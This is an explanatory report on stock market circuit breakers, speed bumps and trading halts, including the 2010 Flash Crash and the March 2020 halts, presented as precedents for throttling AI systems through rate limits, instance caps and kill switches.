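# Stock market circuit breakers and trading speed bumps as precedents for throttling AI

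## What are circuit breakers and speed bumps, and why compare them with slowing down AI?

A stock market circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops trading for a set time once a price has moved by a set amount. A speed bump is a deliberate delay, usually well under a second, that an exchange adds to incoming orders. US stock exchanges adopted their first circuit breakers in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. Speed bumps followed about 25 years later, when most trading was between competing computer programs.

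Automation has worsened the problem that these brakes address. Trading programs react to one another faster than people can work out what is happening, and closing the market to stop them also stops everyone else. Fast-acting AI systems raise a similar worry, and some researchers have proposed ways to slow them down in an emergency without switching them off. Markets have used such brakes for decades, with real money at stake, and their records are detailed enough for economists to check some of the effects.

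### How an electronic exchange works

An electronic exchange is essentially a computer that keeps a list of offers to buy or sell and matches them. The list, called the order book, holds every offer that nobody has yet taken up. *Limit order books*, a survey of the research by Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010), found this arrangement in more than half of the world's financial markets.

A trader who will pay at most $10.00 for a share sends a limit order at that price. If no seller accepts $10.00, the order waits in the order book until one does or the trader cancels it. The highest price among the waiting buyers is the best bid, the lowest among the waiting sellers is the best offer (or ask), and the gap between the two is the spread. A trader in more of a hurry sends a market order, which trades immediately at the best price in the book and, if that doesn't fill it, at progressively worse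 prices. In an example from *Understanding Order Types*, an investor bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a buyer who sends a market order for 1,000 shares at $3.00 gets only half at that price and pays more for the rest.

Liquidity is the quantity that a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Much of it comes from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell, and earn the difference. A market maker who bids $10.00 and offers at $10.01 makes a cent on each share it buys and then sells at those prices. But if bad news breaks while the $10.00 bid still stands, someone who has seen the news will sell to the market maker, leaving it with shares worth less than it paid. Market makers therefore cancel or reprice their orders as soon as anything changes. This is prudent for each firm, but liquidity can disappear just when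 other people want it.

Many market makers are high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within microseconds or milliseconds and hold positions briefly. The Congressional Research Service, in *High Frequency Trading* (2016), found no legal definition of the term and cited estimates that such trading made up roughly 55% of US volume at the time. Some of these firms also practise latency arbitrage, profiting from a price change by trading against orders that have not yet been updated for it. After the price falls, one firm's program tries to cancel the old $10.00 bid while another's tries to sell to it, and the exchange acts on whichever message arrives first.

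Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, timed these races using exchange records that include the losers' failed attempts. In the shares of the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest listed companies, a race took place about once a minute per stock and typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. A person takes about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, which is tens of thousands of times as long. The races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms won more than 80% of them.

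The same share also trades in many places at once. The SEC counted 17 exchanges trading US-listed stocks in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026), up from eight in 2005. The Texas Stock Exchange has since joined them, with live trading from 10 July 2026, according to the law firm Venable's briefing *Texas Stock Exchange Opens for Trading* (2026). About half of all volume trades off the exchanges, through brokers' own systems and private platforms. Programs connect all these venues and carry price changes from one to the next. A 2005 rule also connects them by requiring each venue to guard against trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, though the SEC now proposes to repeal it. If one exchange halts trading alone, its traders may simply move to other venues.

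### How one sale can become a cascade

In this invented example, a stock's best offer is $10.01, and buyers are waiting at five lower prices. The table shows how many shares they want at each price, at the start and after each of three sales.

| Buyers' price | Shares wanted at the start | After a sale of 600 | After a first stop-loss order (300) | After a second stop-loss order (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
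| $10.00 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $9.99 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $9.97 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| $9.90 | 300 | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| $9.75 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 200 |

A fund places a market order to sell 600 shares. It sells 200 at $10.00, 300 at $9.99 and the last 100 at $9.97. The fund gets $9.99 a share on average, and the traded price falls by 0.3%.

But two other investors have stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell that become market orders once the price falls to a chosen level. The first is for 300 shares with a stop price of $9.98. The trade at $9.97 triggers it, and 100 shares sell at $9.97 and 200 at $9.90. The sale at $9.90 triggers the second order, for 400 shares with a stop price of $9.92. Only 100 of those shares can sell at $9.90, and the next highest bid is $9.75.

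The stock is now down 2.5%, although the fund's own sale moved it by only 0.3%. The spread has widened from one cent to 26 cents. There has been no news about the company, and no person has made a decision since the fund started its sale. This is a cascade, a chain in which each automated reaction triggers further reactions faster than people can intervene. In *Regulatory Notice 16-19*, FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, asked its members to warn customers about sell stop orders. These orders can add to the downward pressure when prices fall, and a brief dip may trigger them, so that the customer sells at a low price before the stock recovers.

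The example assumes that no other trader reacts, which is unrealistic. Bargain hunters might step in at $9.90 and limit the fall. Or market makers might cancel the bids in the lower rows before the second stop-loss order arrives, and the price would then fall much further. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that a few shares traded at a penny in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. This happened because no other bids were left in their order books.

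Small flash crashes are common. Nanex, a data firm, coined the term "mini flash crash" for an unbroken price move of at least 0.8% in one stock within a second and a half. The invented stock would qualify if its three sales happened within that time. According to *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, researchers found 18,520 such events between 2006 and 2011, most of them too fast for a person to follow live.

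Many of the events counted in that number were probably not cascades. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, found that a single market order caused most of the price change in at least 60% of such events. This matches the first column of sales in the table, where a big order in a thin book moves the price without a chain reaction. Fewer than 40% of the prices recovered completely within the next hundred trades. So speed alone makes sudden falls common, while feedback between programs seems to explain a smaller share of them. A brake that works against one of these causes may do little about the other.

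### Brakes that stop, brakes that limit, brakes that delay

The broadest circuit breaker is the market-wide halt, which stops trading in all stocks at once. In the United States, it is triggered by a one-day fall in the S&P 500, an index of large companies. According to the SEC's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7% or 13% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day. After a 15-minute halt, trading restarts with a reopening auction, which matches the orders gathered during the halt at a single price. The fall in the invented stock above would not trigger a market-wide halt, because one company's fall barely moves the index.

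A halt also stops people who had no part in the trouble. About $1.1 trillion of US shares traded on an average day in 2025, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). If trading were spread evenly over a six-and-a-half-hour session, a 15-minute halt would hold up roughly $40 billion of trades. Most of those trades would only be delayed, but an investor who needs cash during the halt cannot sell shares to raise it, and nobody has a current price to go by. This is one reason for setting the triggers high. In the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), exchanges and trading firms considered a first trigger of 5% but decided against it, citing the industry's earlier experience with triggers that were too low.

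A kill switch also stops trading, but only for one trader or program, by cancelling all its orders and blocking new ones. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the British rules for investment firms that derives from EU law, requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately, on every venue it connects to. The firm must also know which program, trader or client each order came from. Without that knowledge, it could not cancel a faulty program's orders without cancelling all the others.

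A price band leaves the market open but sets a moving upper and lower limit outside which a stock may not trade. The US system, limit up-limit down (LULD), calculates the band from a reference price, the stock's average over the preceding five minutes. The narrowest band is 5% above and below that price. For a stock that has averaged $10.00, this permits trades between $9.50 and $10.50, so the whole cascade in the table would have fitted inside it. If the next buyer for a third stop-loss order had bid $9.40, the band would have blocked that trade. If the price then stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes, so the band also acts as a circuit breaker.

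A speed bump holds each incoming order, or each order of certain kinds, for a fixed moment before it reaches the book. It doesn't stop trading or restrict the price, and it is always on, whereas a halt or a pause waits for a trigger. Speed bumps are mainly used against latency arbitrage. If the order aimed at an out-of-date $10.00 bid has to wait, the owner of that bid gets time to change it. A speed bump would do very little against the cascade in the table. The delay is too short for a person to react, so unless a program used it to put in new bids, the same sales would go through at the same prices a fraction of a second later.

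The case for slowing or pausing trading programs, rather than banning them, is that they help markets on ordinary days. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) credits automated trading with improving liquidity and many other measures of market quality in normal conditions. It also reports studies in which some types of automated trading made periods of stress worse. Regulators would like to limit that harm without losing the benefits.

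### The corresponding controls for AI

Inference is the computation a trained AI model performs to turn a question or task into an answer or action. Training is the earlier, much longer computation that produces the model. A system that works through a long task on its own may run inference thousands of times, and many copies of one model can do this at the same time.

Throttling means lowering how fast or how much an AI system runs without switching it off. An operator could make each answer slower, which resembles a speed bump, or accept fewer requests per minute. The closest market counterpart to a request limit is a limit on orders, which is less well known than circuit breakers or speed bumps. Article 18 in the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, requires trading venues to limit the number of orders each member sends per second. A member that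 reaches the limit can keep trading, but no faster than the limit allows.

An instance cap limits how many copies of an AI model may run at once. It too is most like the limit on orders per second, because it restricts total activity without slowing any one copy. It is also somewhat like a price band, because ordinary activity continues freely below a ceiling. Switching an AI system off entirely corresponds to the kill switch in trading, and is also called a kill switch.

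Some of these controls already exist as commercial features. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) classifies twenty ways of governing AI at the inference stage and checks them against the products of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three companies offered rate limits, and two offered a way to suspend a running deployment. The twenty do not include a cap on the number of copies. Ansari's ratings show that the technology is in use, but not that it would withstand an operator determined to get around it.

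AI researchers also use "circuit breaker" for a method that changes a model's internal workings so that the model stops partway through producing harmful output. That method is unrelated to trading halts, and in this report the term always has its stock market meaning.

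## What happened in the 2010 Flash Crash, and what did a five-second pause do?

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed within minutes and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash* reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 998.5 points, or about 9%. A five-second trading pause on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) coincided with the turning point in the futures market. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed its trading in individual stocks, while competing exchanges continued at full speed.

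The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, investigated the crash with the SEC. They published their main findings on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes those findings at length and adds an analysis of every trade in the futures contract where the crash began.

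### Fourteen minutes of selling

That contract was the E-mini S&P 500 future. It is worth $50 times the S&P 500 index, or about $55,000 that day. Investors who own shares often sell E-minis to offset their losses if the market falls. The contract trades only on CME's electronic platform. News that affects the whole US stock market tends to move the E-mini's price first.

Worries about European government debt had unsettled markets since the morning. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The regulators did not name the company, but Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

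This rule depends on the assumption that high volume means many willing buyers. If 50,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program's target for the next minute is to sell 4,500. If volume then doubles because other programs are trading rapidly with one another, the target rises to 9,000, even if no new buyer has appeared. The same company had sold a similar quantity once before, using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell that time, according to the staff report, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

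High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts, as did arbitrageurs, who profit when the same thing has two prices. The arbitrageurs bought the cheaper E-minis and at the same time sold the corresponding shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a stock. Their sales spread the selling pressure from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market.

High-frequency traders keep their holdings small, so they soon began selling too. The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts rapidly among themselves, which the staff report likens to hot potato. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading raised the volume that the fund company's program used to set its pace, so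 the program sold faster.

By 2:45:28, waiting buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the quantity at the start of the day. Traders could easily have missed this decline. An SEC official said in an October 2010 speech that the quantity on offer within about 0.1% of the current price had stayed steady for most of the day, so the spread had stayed narrow even as the price dropped. The orders further from the current price, which would have slowed a large fall, had disappeared.

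### Five seconds without a trade

CME had an automatic safeguard called Stop Logic to prevent cascades of stop-loss orders. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), it was meant to keep stop-loss orders from trading below the contract's "no-bust range", the band within which CME would let a trade stand. For the E-mini, this range was six index points in either direction.

Suppose the last trade, at 1,056, triggered a large stop-loss order, but there are too few bids at 1,050 or above to fill it. The rest of the order would have to sell below 1,050, more than six points down. The exchange's computer stops matching orders instead of carrying out that sale. Stop Logic therefore reacts to a shortage of orders near the current price, however far the price has already fallen. Six points was only about 0.6% of the price, while the contract's first daytime price limit that quarter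 was a fall of 110 points, according to CME Group's *Stock Index Price Limits Revised* (2010).

Stop Logic paused trading at 2:45:28, when the E-mini stood at 1,056, its low for the day according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). For five seconds, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no order could trade, so no more stop-loss orders could be triggered and high-frequency traders could not pass contracts to one another. The exchange then reopened with the same auction procedure it uses at the start of a trading day and returned to normal matching at 2:45:33.

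Prices steadied and then rose. By 3:08 the E-mini was back almost to where it had been before the drop.

The fund company's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the other 40,000 afterwards, finishing at about 2:51. It sold faster after the pause than before it, yet the price rose, so a change in buying must explain the recovery.

Five seconds is long enough for a trader at a screen to notice the pause and enter an order, and for a program to recalculate its prices many times, but too short for a firm to hold a meeting or find out why prices have fallen. CME still uses pauses of this type. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes the current version, in which customers can again enter, change and cancel orders for a few seconds, but the exchange rejects mass quotes, the messages market makers use to update many prices at once.

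### The shares that kept falling

Stop Logic could not pause trading on the stock exchanges. In testimony that May, CME Group showed a chart in which the E-mini and the equivalent shares moved almost together until the pause. The futures then stopped falling, while the stock market continued to fall steeply. SPY soon followed the futures up, but many individual stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds, like SPY, whose shares trade on an exchange) kept falling for several more minutes.

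Part of the reason was that many trading firms had set their programs to pause after unusually large price moves, so that a person could check whether the data were right and how much risk the firm was carrying. Regulators' staff interviewed these firms and found that some returned with smaller orders or less generous prices, while others withdrew entirely. Pausing was sensible for each firm, but the firms paused at about the same time, and sell orders kept arriving at exchanges where the usual buyers were missing.

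Some sell orders used up every genuine bid and reached stub quotes. These are token orders at absurd prices, which market makers used to meet a formal duty to quote both a buying and a selling price when they did not want to trade. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, fell from about $40 to one cent. Some buy orders also reached stub offers, and a few shares traded at around $100,000 each. Exchange-traded funds did especially badly. Kirilenko and colleagues cite Ananth Madhavan, who found that the funds with trades at stub-quote prices were those whose trading was spread thinly over many venues.

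Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at least 60% away from their 2:40 prices. Many of the orders came from small investors. The exchanges set 60% as the cut-off and cancelled the trades beyond it, nearly 21,000 according to PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

They chose the cut-off for cancelling trades after the event. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who sold at $17 did not. A trader who bought at $15 and resold at $30 as the price recovered could have the purchase cancelled but not the sale, and would then owe a share that had gone back up to $40. Firms that expect this have a reason to stay out of the next crash, when their bids would be most useful. CME Group asked regulators to set uniform rules in advance for cancelling trades, and to abolish stub quotes.

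### A brake on one exchange only

The NYSE had a mechanism for slowing trading in single stocks, called the liquidity replenishment point. If a stock's price moved too far in a short time, the exchange switched that stock from automatic matching to an auction run by a person on the trading floor. The slowdown could last from a fraction of a second to a minute or two, and was meant to give new orders time to arrive and refill the order book.

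No other exchange had to slow down with the NYSE. A 2005 rule barred trading at a worse price than the best one displayed elsewhere, but it protected only prices available immediately and automatically. Once the NYSE switched a stock to the slower auction, other venues could ignore its price. CME Group listed the times at which Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture reached their replenishment points, and described how orders then went to venues with less liquidity. Procter & Gamble's lowest price on the NYSE was about $56, according to the exchange, while the stock traded below $40 elsewhere.

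That gap is consistent with two effects of the slowdown. It may have protected the people whose orders stayed at the NYSE, and it may also have made things worse for everyone else by taking the largest pool of bids out of reach. The second possibility was among the six working hypotheses in the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), according to Compliance Week's summary. But the price difference alone cannot show how much harm the slowdown did, because the NYSE's own bids might have run out, as bids did on other exchanges, if it had kept matching orders automatically.

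The market-wide halts never triggered. Under the rules at the time, the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, slightly more than the actual fall. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because that threshold no longer applied after 2:30 p.m. Within weeks, regulators introduced a five-minute halt for single stocks that moved 10% in five minutes, which they later replaced with price bands. They also later lowered the market-wide thresholds.

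### What the high-frequency traders did

Many people suspected that high-frequency traders caused the crash, or made it worse by pulling out of the market. Kirilenko and colleagues could test this for the E-mini because their data record every trade from 3 to 6 May 2010, the account on each side, and which account had accepted the other's waiting order. More than 15,000 accounts traded in those four days.

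They sorted the accounts by behaviour. An account counted as an intermediary if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash, ended each day with a position that averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume, and stayed close to that position throughout the day. They called the 16 busiest intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. Because the sorting used only those three days, an account that behaved differently in the crash stayed in its group.

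The 16 accounts made up 34% of volume on the three ordinary days and 29% on 6 May. Total volume more than doubled that day, so they were trading more contracts than usual and had not withdrawn from the market. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. The two groups combined could not have absorbed even a tenth of the 75,000 contracts that the fund company was selling.

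To see whether their conduct changed, the researchers compared each group's holdings with the price, second by second:

Δy(t) = α + φ·Δy(t−1) + δ·y(t−1) + Σ β(i)·Δp(t−i) + ε(t), with i running from 0 to 20

Here y(t) is the number of contracts the group holds in second t, Δy(t) is the change in that number, and Δp(t−i) is the change in price i seconds earlier. The β terms measure how the group's trading varies with price changes, and δ measures how quickly the group returns to a small position. The last term, ε(t), is what the equation leaves unexplained.

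On ordinary days, High Frequency Traders bought in the seconds when the price was rising and sold when it was falling. Market Makers did the reverse, as textbooks describe. During the fall on 6 May, the relationship between Market Makers' trading and the price changed. For High Frequency Traders, only one price term differed significantly from its usual value, and a joint test found no significant change.

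High Frequency Traders also traded like latency arbitrageurs, buying at the best offer just before it rose. They made 58% of purchases from waiting sellers in the last 100 contracts before a rise, compared with 34% in general. The pattern on 6 May was similar.

So the evidence counts against the idea that these programs malfunctioned or panicked in the E-mini, but they may still have made the fall worse. A program that sells as the price falls and holds only a small position does little damage when there are plenty of other buyers. On 6 May there were not, and shortly before the pause these accounts sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively while prices dropped further. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2010), an earlier version of the study, concluded that high-frequency trading appeared to have exacerbated the fall. The published version makes no causal claim from its regressions.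 The fall lasted only 808 seconds, so the test could have missed a modest change in behaviour. The data also cover a single futures contract, so they don't show how such firms behaved in the individual stocks where bids vanished.

### Was the sell program the cause?

Many traders doubted the official account. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported scepticism about the hot-potato explanation in particular. CME Group defended the fund company, pointing out that its sale of 75,000 contracts was 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and that it made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes when prices fell fastest.

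These percentages are a poor measure of the program's weight, because total volume included contracts that high-frequency traders were passing among themselves. The price moves when lasting buyers don't match the selling. Kirilenko and colleagues calculated this imbalance during the fall for accounts that ended the day with a substantial position, and found that the sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than the buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 over the same period, so without it, these investors' buying and selling would have roughly balanced if everyone else had acted the same way. Others would surely have acted differently, but the comparison makes it hard to dismiss the program as a minor factor.

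The selling program was not the only cause, however. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit". David Easley and two co-authors, in work that Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found signs of abnormal order flow in the hours before the program started. The data firm Nanex argued that the seller placed only orders that waited for a buyer, which would have made its selling less aggressive than the regulators implied, but Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen later studied the seller's trading and found that half its orders were market orders.

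In April 2015, US authorities named another suspected contributor to the crash. They charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' home in west London, with spoofing, which meant placing orders he intended to cancel to create a false impression of selling pressure. According to the CFTC's complaint, his program had kept close to $200 million of these sell orders in the E-mini book for more than two hours before the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016.

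Sarao's plea established that he had deceived the market, but not that he had caused the crash. False sell orders on that scale could well have discouraged buyers and helped thin out the order book. But according to the authorities' timeline, he switched his program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall, and removing the false orders should have made the market look less threatening. It seems plausible that his orders contributed to the crash, but the sell program and the shortage of buyers explain more of the timing.

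### How much credit does the pause deserve?

CME Group said that the pause let traders supply badly needed liquidity and ultimately led to the rally. The regulators' staff similarly concluded that a pause can give traders time to reconsider and programs time to reset. CME had an interest in this conclusion, since it owned the mechanism and was urging regulators to require something similar on the stock exchanges. But the timing fits its account, because the fall ended in the same second that trading stopped and did not resume when trading did, even though the largest seller was still selling.

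No one can know whether prices would have recovered without the pause. The E-mini had dropped more than 5% in four and a half minutes with no news to justify it, and bargain hunters might have arrived within seconds anyway. Stop Logic was also almost certain to trigger near the low, because it triggers when nearby bids run out, and prices often turn once the last forced sellers have traded. The pause and the rebound would therefore probably have occurred close together even if the pause had no effect.

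The stock market, which had no such pause and kept falling, is a poor control because it differed in too many other ways, including its stub quotes, its scattered venues and the NYSE's slowdown. SPY had no pause either, yet it began to recover shortly after the E-mini. Arbitrageurs may have spread the recovery from the E-mini to SPY, as they had spread the fall, in which case the pause helped SPY too. Or buyers may have been returning to both markets anyway.

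After the pause, seven of the terms that describe high-frequency traders' behaviour differed significantly from normal, compared with one during the fall. Their trading followed the current price change less closely than usual. This would be expected if the pause had broken a feedback loop, but rising prices alone might produce the same result. The trading data also contain only completed trades, so they do not show which new bids arrived during the five seconds, or whether people or programs placed them.

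The pause probably helped, because it blocked the next round of stop-loss sales when almost no bids remained. No one knows how much further the E-mini would have fallen without it. The benefit also depended on buyers being willing to return within five seconds, and in many individual stocks that afternoon they took far longer.

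## Have market-wide trading halts calmed falling markets?

Market-wide halts have generally stopped trading as designed, but nobody has shown convincingly that they calm a falling market. US exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, and on three of those days the S&P 500 closed below its level when the halt began. South Korea's main share index triggered eleven halts in 2026, with similarly mixed results. Prices became less volatile after the US halts, but they might have done so anyway.

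CME's pause in May 2010 lasted five seconds and covered one futures contract. A market-wide halt stops every stock for at least 15 minutes, so people as well as programs have time to act.

### From the 1987 crash to today's thresholds

On 19 October 1987, the Dow fell 22.6%. A presidential task force on the crash, led by Nicholas Brady, argued in January 1988 that the disorder had worked like unplanned circuit breakers, because the market could absorb only so much selling. It said exchanges would do better to design and coordinate halts in advance than to rely on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

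The SEC approved the first rules that October. A 250-point fall in the Dow would stop trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall for two hours. The stated purpose, quoted in IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*, was to give people more information in extreme conditions and a better chance to assess it.

In 1988, the 250-point trigger was 12% of the Dow, but the percentage shrank as share prices rose. The exchanges shortened the halts to 30 and 60 minutes in 1996, and in January 1997 they raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points. By October 1997, a 350-point fall was only 4.54% of the Dow.

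The Dow fell that far on 27 October 1997, and trading stopped for the first time under the rules, at 2:36 p.m. Trading resumed at 3:06, and the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes. This set off the second halt, which closed the market for the rest of the day with the index down 7.2%.

SEC staff concluded that the triggers were far too low. The Dow had fallen as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little evidence that buyers had run out. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group reported that people in the industry suspected the second trigger had encouraged selling after the first halt, because it was so close to the first trigger and would end trading for the day.

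In April 1998 the exchanges switched from points to percentages and set the triggers at 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to halt trading in the Flash Crash of 2010, when the Dow fell about 9%. In 2012 the exchanges adopted the present triggers of 7%, 13% and 20%, and replaced the Dow with the broader S&P 500. The first trigger had shrunk from 12% to less than 5% because it was a fixed number of points while share prices rose, and the exchanges then raised it to 10% and later cut it to 7%. They made these last two changes in response to the falls of 1997 and 2010, and the present triggers are in effect a compromise between the earlier ones, according to the Working Group.

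### The three thresholds in practice

Suppose the S&P 500 closed yesterday at 6,000. Today's thresholds are then:

| Fall from yesterday's close | Index value | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | Trading continues |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

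If the index touches 5,580 at 11:00, trading stops until 11:15. The 7% halt can happen only once a day, so if the index recovers to 5,700 and falls through 5,580 again at noon, trading continues. Trading would next halt at 5,220. If the index first reaches 5,580 at 3:26 p.m., trading continues, and only a fall to 4,800 can stop it before the normal close at 4:00.

### Four halts in March 2020

All four halts of March 2020 came at the 7% threshold, as investors took in the spread of Covid-19. The SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study them. The resulting Working Group took advice from six trading and investment firms, and published these times and prices:

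| Date | Trading stopped | After reopening | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | Rose at first, to 5.5% down | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | Rose somewhat, then fell | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | Reopened lower, recovered, fell late in the day | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | Fell further, then rallied | −9.8% | −5.2% |

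The halt mechanism worked, and more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading on time. Every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each 15-minute halt, so some stocks did not trade for close to half an hour.

Buyers and sellers also returned after the halts. The reopening auctions were smaller than a normal morning's opening auctions, but many stocks had already held an opening auction before the halt. For the three morning halts, the Working Group found that the combined volume of the opening and reopening auctions was about the same as the volume of the opening auctions in January 2020. However, the reopening auctions relied heavily on a few firms. In almost every category of stock and fund, the five firms that had been busiest in January had a larger share of the reopening auctions than of ordinary opening auctions.

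The group measured volatility by how much the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer moved from one second to the next. These movements were unusually large on the four days and shrank soon after trading resumed. The group concluded that volatility then fell close to its January level, but its detailed analysis supports this only for exchange-traded funds and similar products. Volatility in ordinary stocks fell only to about the level of the other turbulent days that spring.

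Reopening was hardest on 16 March. The halt came one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 stocks had gone through their opening auctions, so there were few fresh prices to restart from. More individual stocks hit their own trading pauses in the next half-hour than after any other halt. Most pauses after the morning halts came from prices rising too fast. Some firms were also unsure how to submit or cancel orders, because exchanges handled orders differently. One of Cboe's exchanges, for example, refused new orders in the securities it listed until five minutes before the scheduled restart, while its sister exchanges accepted them throughout. The fourth reopening was the quickest, partly because firms had practice by then.

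The group recommended keeping the thresholds and the 15-minute halt. It called the S&P 500 calculation a single point of failure and wanted an independent backup for it. It also wanted annual rehearsals for the most important trading firms, and asked exchanges to reduce the number of trades reported after a halt had begun. CME had already agreed to reopen its index futures five minutes before the stock market, so that traders would have a current price. The halt rules had been a pilot since 2012, and the NYSE then asked the SEC to make them permanent.

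### Why calm after a halt proves little

The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It may be right, but comparing prices before and after a halt can't settle the matter. The effect of a halt is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if trading had continued:

effect of the halt = volatility after the halt − volatility at the same time without a halt

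Researchers can measure volatility after a halt, but not what it would have been without the halt. Suppose volatility is 10 before a halt and 6 afterwards. The same data would fit a halt that reduced volatility by 4, if it would otherwise have stayed at 10, or one that raised it by 1, if it would otherwise have dropped to 5.

Volatility would probably drop even without a halt, because a halt begins at an extreme moment and most later moments are less extreme. Three of the four US halts also came within six minutes of the opening, and the first 15 minutes are often the most volatile part of the day. For 16 March, the "before" measurement covers a single second of trading.

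Other events also moved prices. The Federal Reserve cut interest rates to almost zero on 15 March and announced emergency lending on 17 March. The S&P 500 rose on the day after each of the first three halts, but it is hard to attribute the 6% rise on 17 March to a 15-minute halt the day before.

One way round the problem is to compare days just past the threshold with days that narrowly missed it, but there are hardly any such days. By the time of the study, the S&P 500 had fallen 6% or more on only five days since price bands for single stocks were introduced. Trading was halted on four of them. On the fifth, 11 March 2020, the index fell 6.07% and then turned around without a halt. One such day is enough to show that a steep fall can end without a halt, but not to estimate how often that happens.

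*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* applies a more careful method, difference-in-differences, to detailed trading records from March 2020. The method compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in an unaffected group. The results were mixed. Volatility and spreads increased immediately after trading resumed, but so did trading volume and buying of the stocks that had fallen furthest. The study concludes that the halts helped to stabilise the market. However, a market-wide halt affects every US stock, so any comparison has to use other days or other markets, which may differ for reasons unrelated to the halt.

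*Circuit breakers and market quality*, a paper by the World Federation of Exchanges, reached a similar conclusion. It found that returns steadied and selling pressure eased after the March 2020 halts, although Investment Executive reports that it also found wider spreads. The federation is the trade body for the exchanges that run the halts, so its favourable conclusion deserves some caution. The finding of wider spreads is harder to dismiss because it goes against the federation's interests and the other study found the same.

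Researchers have far more cases to study when trading halts in individual securities than when it halts across the market. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020) examined 10,000 single-security halts that occurred on European trading venues in 2016. They found lower volatility and wider spreads after the halts, according to Shearman's *European Securities and Markets Authority Publishes Evidence*. With a sample that large, the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. But volatility also tends to subside after extreme moves without a halt, so the halts may not have caused the decline. The findings also may not apply to market-wide halts, because a halt in one stock leaves investors free to trade everything else.

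### South Korea's halts in 2026

South Korea has since had more market-wide halts than the United States has ever had. The KOSPI index tracks the country's main stock market, and the KOSDAQ index tracks a second market, mostly for smaller companies. If either index stays at least 8% below its previous close for one minute, trading in that market stops for 20 minutes. A fall of 15% triggers a second stage, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

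The Korean halt handles orders differently from the American one. 성 (2026) explains in *美 CPI 쇼크에 '휘청'⋯코스피·코스닥 나란히 '서킷 브레이커'* that traders may cancel orders during the 20-minute halt but not enter new ones. The exchange then gathers orders for ten minutes and matches them at a single price. Continuous trading therefore stops for about half an hour, and buyers can enter new orders only in the last ten minutes.

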